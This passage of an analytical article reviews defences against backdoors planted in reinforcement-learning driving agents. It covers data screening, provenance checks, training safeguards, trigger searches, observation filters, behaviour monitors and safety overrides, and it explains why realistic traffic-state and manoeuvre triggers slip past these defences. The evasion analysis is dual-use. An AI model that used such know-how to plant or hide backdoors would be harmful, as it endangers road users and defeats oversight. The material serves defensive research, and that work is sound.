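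Avoiding reinforcement learning would not remove the danger. On the easy task, the attack by Chen and colleagues also worked against an agent that had only learned to copy recorded actions.

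## How well backdoors can be detected, removed or contained

Developers can look for a backdoor in the training data or in the finished agent. They can also try to remove it from the agent, filter what the agent observes on the road, or overrule the agent's decisions. Nearly all of these defences assume something about the trigger, and many of the assumptions come from image classification, where triggers are usually patches.

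| Defence | Assumption | Patch | Traffic state | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | Poisoned samples look unusual | Often true | False if the attacker picks an ordinary state | False for each single step |
| Searching the finished agent | A search can find the trigger | Often true | True if the agent has few inputs | Doubtful for long manoeuvres |
| Cleaning the agent | Further training includes the trigger | False unless the developer has found the patch | Sometimes true by chance | Rarely true by chance |
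| Filtering observations | The trigger differs from normal observations | Often true | False | False |
| Limiting the planner | The harmful action is recognisably unsafe | Depends on the action | Depends on the action | Depends on the action |

### Screening the training data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are two ways to find poisoned samples by looking at how a trained network represents them. For spectral signatures, the developer runs the samples through the network and records the values in a hidden layer. For each label, the developer then finds the direction in which these values vary most and discards the samples farthest out along it.

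This works if the poisoned samples form a group whose average lies far from the average of the clean ones. If a share p of the samples is poisoned and the two averages are a distance Δ apart, the poisoning adds

p(1 − p)Δ²

to the variance along the line between them. With few poisoned samples, Δ has to be very large for that direction to stand out.

Yu and Liu tried both methods on their manoeuvre backdoor. They ran the trained agent in the simulator to collect 24,000 samples, 494 of them poisoned, and grouped all the samples using the agent's five actions as labels. With about 2.1% of the samples poisoned, the poisoning would double the natural variance only if the averages of the poisoned and clean samples were seven standard deviations apart, but the poisoned samples lay within the range of the clean ones.

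Activation clustering splits the samples into two groups by their activations in the network's last hidden layer, assuming that poisoned samples will form their own group. Yu and Liu found that the groups did not match the poisoned and clean samples, and for some actions they were almost reversed. Having few poisoned samples is a problem here too, because splitting the large clean group in half can produce tighter clusters than separating out a few hundred poisoned samples.

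Yu and Liu also say their backdoor is hard to defend against because no fixed action marks a sample as poisoned, whereas in image classification each poisoned sample has one wrong label. Their trigger and the harmful actions that follow it extend over many steps, and the agent learns those actions from rewards. They conclude that a defence would have to examine sequences of steps.

That explanation doesn't apply to *Stop-and-Go*, where the trigger is a single traffic state and the attacker does specify the harmful action. Wang and colleagues tested the same two methods on 80,000 genuine samples and 800 trigger samples, divided into acceleration and deceleration. Spectral signatures again failed to separate the trigger samples from the genuine ones. The attackers had chosen the triggers to resemble genuine traffic.

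Wang and colleagues judged the clusters by their silhouette score, which is close to 1 when points lie much nearer to their own cluster than to the other one. Poisoned data should score clearly higher than genuine data, but the scores were 0.75 and 0.74, respectively. The genuine data already formed two neat clusters, so finding two clusters was no evidence of poisoning. The score is also an average over all samples, and the triggers made up only 1% of them.

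Neither study tested the detectors on a patch trigger in the same agent, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the realistic triggers and how much from applying these methods to reinforcement learning.

### Checking where the data came from

Data provenance is the record of who collected a dataset, who has handled it since, and what they changed. Burbano and colleagues recommend that developers audit their data sources and that policymakers encourage stronger provenance checks. For example, if the recording car cryptographically signs each file, a developer can detect any later edit without knowing what the trigger looks like.

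In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, the attacker is an outside annotator who changes recorded actions and rewards. A developer who kept the original files could stop this attack by comparing them with the annotated data, which would expose the changes.

A developer without the originals could check whether the records are consistent. The reward in a driving dataset usually comes from a known formula, so software can recalculate it, and can also compare each action with what happened next. If the file shows a sharp left turn but the car's later positions run straight ahead, somebody has probably replaced the action. Several of the attacks described earlier leave such contradictions because they pair a harmful action with the results of a sensible one.

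Signatures don't help if the attacker controls the recording equipment, stages the trigger in real traffic, or is a contractor who runs the training and changes rewards in memory. Small edits can also pass as sensor noise. In one of Burbano and colleagues' lane-keeping tests, changing 10% of the data by at most 0.1% of the largest recorded value made the controller amplify a disturbance 2.5 times.

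None of the attack studies described here reports testing provenance or consistency checks against a backdoored planner. The argument for using these checks is that they look for tampering, which every data-poisoning attack involves, while a careful attacker can evade statistical screening by avoiding unusual samples.

### Training methods that limit poisoned data

A developer who can't identify the poisoned samples can try to reduce their influence. Chen and colleagues tested two such defenses against the backdoor that two passing cars activate. Trajectory smoothing evens out sudden changes in the recorded movements before training. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits how much unusual samples can change the network and adds random noise to each update.

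The table shows their results on the easy task, with the trigger present.

| Defence | Failures, braking | Return, braking | Failures, left turn | Return, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35 | 100% | 7 |
| Smoothing | 21% | 319 | 100% | 67 |
| DP-SGD | 100% | 36 | 100% | 15 |

Smoothing worked well when the backdoor's target action was braking but prevented no failures when it was a left turn. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, as 24% and 31% of drives failed in the braking tests and every drive failed in the left-turn tests.

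Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothing works poorly on turning because turning involves both steering and speed. Another possibility is that smoothing weakened both the braking and the turning. A car may still reach its destination if it brakes half as hard, but turning half as sharply still takes it off the road, only later. The rise in the left-turn return from 7 to 67 fits this explanation. The published comparison covers only triggered drives, so it doesn't show whether smoothing made normal driving worse, for example by removing genuine emergency manoeuvres from the data.

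DP-SGD works best as a defense when poisoned samples produce unusually large gradients. Chen and colleagues believe theirs did not. The attacker also poisoned 10% of the data, and limiting each sample's influence does little when so many samples change the network in the same way.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, is a milder defence. It did not stop the insurance attack in *Stop-and-Go*, but it worked better for Burbano and colleagues against the resonance planted in the control layer. The table shows the largest amplification after poisoning.

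| Controller | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane-keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane-keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The results with regularisation are the best from a range of penalty strengths, and Burbano and colleagues don't report how these penalties affect ordinary driving. For a PID controller, an extremely strong penalty reduces all three constants to zero, so the controller amplifies nothing because it produces no output. For an LQR controller, the penalty acts on intermediate quantities in the calculation rather than the final constants, which may be why it had no effect in cruise control.

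### A guarantee for simple controllers

Burbano and colleagues therefore designed a stronger defence for LQR controllers. It looks for the constants K that give the best performance on the recorded data, subject to

largest amplification < γ for every possible alteration of size ε or less

where the developer chooses γ and ε. If an attacker has changed each recorded value by at most ε, the true data must be among the possibilities that the calculation covers.

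There are infinitely many such alterations, so a computer can't check them one by one. Burbano and colleagues use a result from control theory, the matrix S-lemma, to replace them with a single condition that standard software can handle. Their graph for cruise control shows that the defended controller no longer has the planted resonance and responds to different frequencies much like a clean one. They also report several simulations in which the attacker could not cause crashes.

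The guarantee fails if the attacker changes any value by more than ε. A developer can't solve this just by choosing a very large ε, because there may then be no controller that meets the condition. The guarantee also depends on a linear model of the car, in which doubling a disturbance doubles the response. A neural planner has no such simple relationship between input and output, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

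### Searching the finished agent

A buyer who receives only the finished agent can't inspect its training data, but can test how it behaves. Testing may be fairly easy if the trigger is a single state and the agent has few inputs. The agent in *Stop-and-Go* observes two positions and two speeds. Trying 40 values for each speed and 100 for the gap between the cars gives 160,000 combinations. Repeating this at ten places around the ring would take 1.6 million runs of a small network, which an ordinary computer could complete in minutes.

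The tester would search a grid of traffic states for ones where the agent accelerates when it needs to brake. The grid could be fairly coarse, because the backdoor responded even when the traffic differed from the chosen state by 12% or more. So the insurance backdoor was not necessarily hard to find, even though the statistical detectors failed. The congestion backdoor would be harder to recognise, since braking gently in slow traffic isn't obviously wrong.

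The same approach is infeasible for Yu and Liu's agent. With three quantities for each of seven vehicles, and ten possible values for each quantity, there would be 10²¹ combinations at a single moment. The trigger also extends over time, and an attacking car with five possible actions could perform about 9.8 million different ten-step sequences from each starting position.

A search for manoeuvres that trigger a backdoor has to concentrate on promising ones, so it can easily miss the trigger. Burbano and colleagues tried Acero, a tool that looks for dangerous manoeuvres by choosing, at each step, the action that most reduces the time to a collision. They ran it 30 times on each controller, which took more than 15 hours per controller. Acero found one crash with the backdoored PID controller and none with the LQR controller. Their attack has to let the gap grow before closing it rapidly, so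 a tool that always takes the most immediately dangerous step will usually miss it.

As Yu and Liu describe it, PolicyCleanse (2023) looks further ahead by training an opponent whose reward is the reverse of the suspect agent's. If the opponent finds moves that make the agent's total reward collapse, the agent may have a backdoor. Yu and Liu expect the method to struggle with their triggers because they extend over several steps, but they didn't test this. Their objection isn't fully convincing, since PolicyCleanse was designed for contests in which an opponent's moves activate the backdoor.

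*Plan2Cleanse*, one of its successors, searches for such moves with Monte-Carlo planning, which simulates many possible sequences and spends more time on the ones that look promising. This seems better suited to Burbano and colleagues' attack than Acero's step-by-step choices are, because it can choose a move that leads to a safer position now but a crash later. In traffic, however, the search would also have to choose among many cars and starting positions.

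BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) instead try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent to ignore it. According to *BehaviorGuard*, they don't need to know which attack was used. But Chen, who also led the work on BIRD, left BIRD out of the tests on passing cars because it assumes the trigger is a static patch. Any success against patches is therefore weak evidence that these methods would find a trigger that is a manoeuvre.

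*BehaviorGuard* also points out that PolicyCleanse, BIRD and SHINE all rely on unusual rewards. They could miss a backdoor that leaves the reward normal. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, for example, the trigger raised the reward while making the robot less safe. A search for low rewards would miss that backdoor, though the developer could search for high safety costs instead.

Ordinary test driving may also expose an environment trigger, because the trigger can occur by accident. If two cars pass together in 0.130% of passing events, as Chen and colleagues estimated, a tester would need about 2,300 passes for a 95% chance of seeing the pattern at least once. For the manoeuvre in the earlier example, which begins in one moment out of 200,000, the tester would need about 600,000 moments. That is roughly 170 hours if each moment lasts a second, which a simulator could cover quickly.

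Testing an agent in simulated traffic to find a backdoor triggered by certain manoeuvres assumes that those manoeuvres occur as often in the simulation as in real traffic. Someone would also have to notice that the resulting crash wasn't an ordinary failure. This kind of test would never reveal a backdoor triggered by a printed patch that only the attacker has.

### Cleaning the agent

If a search finds the trigger, the developer can retrain the agent with the trigger present and the correct reward until the harmful response disappears. PolicyCleanse, BIRD and SHINE all include some form of retraining. *BehaviorGuard* criticises retraining for the resources it requires, and a buyer may not have a suitable simulator to do it in.

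The repair also depends on how accurately the search reconstructed the trigger, because an agent could learn to ignore the reconstruction and still respond to the original. This risk seems greater when the trigger is a manoeuvre, because the developer may find one version of it and miss others with different speeds or distances.

Further training without the trigger is much less promising. A patch never appears in clean data, so nothing directly corrects the agent's response to it. A manoeuvre that begins about once every 200,000 steps would appear about five times in a million training steps. The designer's reward would discourage the crash each time, but five times may be too few to change the agent's behaviour.

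Another defense from image classification removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since the backdoor may depend on them. It seems poorly suited to traffic triggers, because the neurons that process speeds and gaps are active in ordinary driving. Wang and colleagues note that it can also reduce normal performance, and weight clipping had a similar drawback in Ma and colleagues' tests.

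Retraining from scratch avoids the need to find the trigger, but only if the data and the training software are both trustworthy.

### Filtering what the agent observes

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed a defence that filters the agent's observations without changing the agent itself. The developer first collects clean observations and finds the directions in which they vary most. These directions span the "safe subspace". While the agent is operating, the filter keeps only the part of each observation that lies in this subspace.

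Suppose the trigger adds a change δ to the observation o. Writing P for the filter, the agent receives

P(o + δ) = P(o) + P(δ)

If the trigger δ lies entirely outside E, the filter P maps it to zero, and the agent receives the same observation with and without the trigger. This is the core of the guarantee. The agent can still lose performance because the filter discards useful details, but the trigger can't reduce it further.

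The defence should work well against a patch in the corner of an Atari screen if that corner is always black. Clean images never vary there, so the filter turns the patch black again. But every part of a car camera's image changes with the road, the light and the weather, so some of the patch would probably survive.

The guarantee requires the trigger to lie outside the directions that the filter keeps. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) makes a similar assumption, that normal observations stay within a bound along the discarded directions, and places its triggers there. The filter can stop an attacker who follows this rule.

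An in-distribution trigger violates the condition. In *Stop-and-Go*, the trigger consists of two speeds and a gap, all of which vary constantly in normal traffic. The agent needs these values to drive, so the filter has to keep them and passes the trigger δ through unchanged (P(δ) = δ). The filter has to keep each step in a manoeuvre for the same reason. Filtering out the trigger would also hide real vehicles from the agent.

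Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis looked for signs of in-distribution triggers in the network's internal activity. *BehaviorGuard* describes their detector as effective against well-hidden triggers but notes that it can't correct the agent's actions. This approach may miss some backdoors, since Yu and Liu's poisoned samples did not stand out in the network's last hidden layer. But activation clustering is only one way to examine this activity, and a detector that learns what normal activity looks like might do better.

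STRIP, a filter for image classifiers, is harder to apply to traffic states than to images. It blends an incoming image with several others and checks whether the classification stays suspiciously constant, as it might if a patch determined the result. But averaging two plausible sets of positions and speeds can produce an impossible one, as Wang and colleagues point out in another context, and we learn little from an agent's response to impossible traffic.

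### Watching for unusual behaviour

*BehaviorGuard* ignores the trigger and monitors the agent's choices. Its lead author, Yinbo Yu, also led the work on the highway backdoor. For each step, the method calculates a drift score,

½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability that the agent currently gives to action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) The method flags a run if its average drift and its share of rare scores are together higher than in 95% of clean runs.

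The score doesn't depend on whether the trigger is a patch, a state or a manoeuvre. But it compares each action with the agent's usual behaviour and doesn't account for what the traffic requires. Suppose an agent's probability of braking averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the probability rises to 0.9, braking alone adds about 155 to the score, whether a child has run into the road or an attacker has activated a backdoor.

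Missing an attack is the more dangerous error. In the two-lane insurance attack, the backdoor worked mainly by keeping the agent from braking. Continuing as usual would produce a low drift score, even though it led to a crash.

False alarms would also be common. The threshold flags 5% of clean runs by design, so a fleet of 1,000 cars making ten trips a day would produce about 500 false alarms daily if each trip counted as a run.

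*BehaviorGuard* can intervene when the drift score stays high for several steps in a row, sometimes replacing the agent's action with the one that was most common at the same point in clean runs. This may work in a game that always starts the same way. On a road, traffic differs from trip to trip, so the usual action at a given point is unrelated to the current traffic and could itself cause a crash. A driving version would need to choose a replacement that suits the traffic at that moment.

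Another weakness is that the method needs clean runs, but the defender is assumed to have only the suspect agent. Statistics from that agent would already include any changes the backdoor made to its normal behaviour. Statistics from a trusted agent would avoid this, but a developer who had a trusted agent could use it to drive instead.

*BehaviorGuard* claims better protection and efficiency than earlier methods across a range of benchmarks. *PolicyGuard* (2026), another recent defence that works while the agent is operating, aims to judge individual steps. This matters for driving because a car may crash long before a trip is over.

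### Limiting what the planner may do

A safety check compares the planned motion with fixed rules and can overrule the planner, so it doesn't have to recognise the trigger. The time it has to act depends on the attack. In the single-lane insurance attack, the cars were 2.17 metres apart and closing at 1.76 metres per second when the agent began to accelerate. If the check could brake at 6 metres per second squared without delay, it could wait about 0.8 seconds and still prevent the crash. With a half-second reaction time, it would have to detect the danger within 0.3 seconds.

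Yu and Liu's attacks leave more time before a crash. On the highway, crashes came an average of 2.6 seconds after one trigger and 2.3 seconds after the other. In the overtaking scenario, the average was 4.4 seconds. A rule against moving into an occupied lane or closing too fast on another car could prevent many of these crashes. A check that the planned path stays on the road should stop the sudden left turn in Chen and colleagues' attack.

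Sudden braking is harder to prevent because it is often the right response to danger, and a safety check may also brake suddenly. A rule could allow hard braking only when perception detects an obstacle, but the car then could not brake hard for an obstacle that perception had missed. The congestion attack is even harder to prevent, since the car brakes moderately and violates no obvious rule. A safety check would also not stop a route planner from taking the passenger to the wrong place.

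When the check rejects a plan, a fallback planner has to take over. It could bring the car to a safe stop or keep driving by simple rules. It must not share the main planner's training data or software, or it might contain the same backdoor. It should also have an independent view of the road where possible, because otherwise both planners could act on the same false perception.

Even with a sound fallback planner, an attacker has some influence over the car. If the trigger makes the main planner propose something dangerous, the check will reject the plan and the car may stop. An attacker could use such stops to block a road or cause a rear-end collision, though this would usually be less serious than carrying out the dangerous plan.

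An agent trained to keep to a safety limit still needs an outside check, because an attacker who controls the training can teach it an exception. Guo and colleagues' backdoored robots usually kept to such a limit until the trigger appeared.

In the main experiments of the driving studies described here, no separate safety layer could overrule the backdoored agent. Burbano and colleagues also assume that the victim has no evasive strategy, and they leave anomaly detection for future work. A direct test of a safety layer would run a clean agent, a backdoored agent, and the same backdoored agent with the safety layer in identical traffic that contains the trigger. It should count collisions among the vehicles behind the ego vehicle as well as those involving the ego vehicle, and record how often the safety layer intervenes when nothing is wrong.
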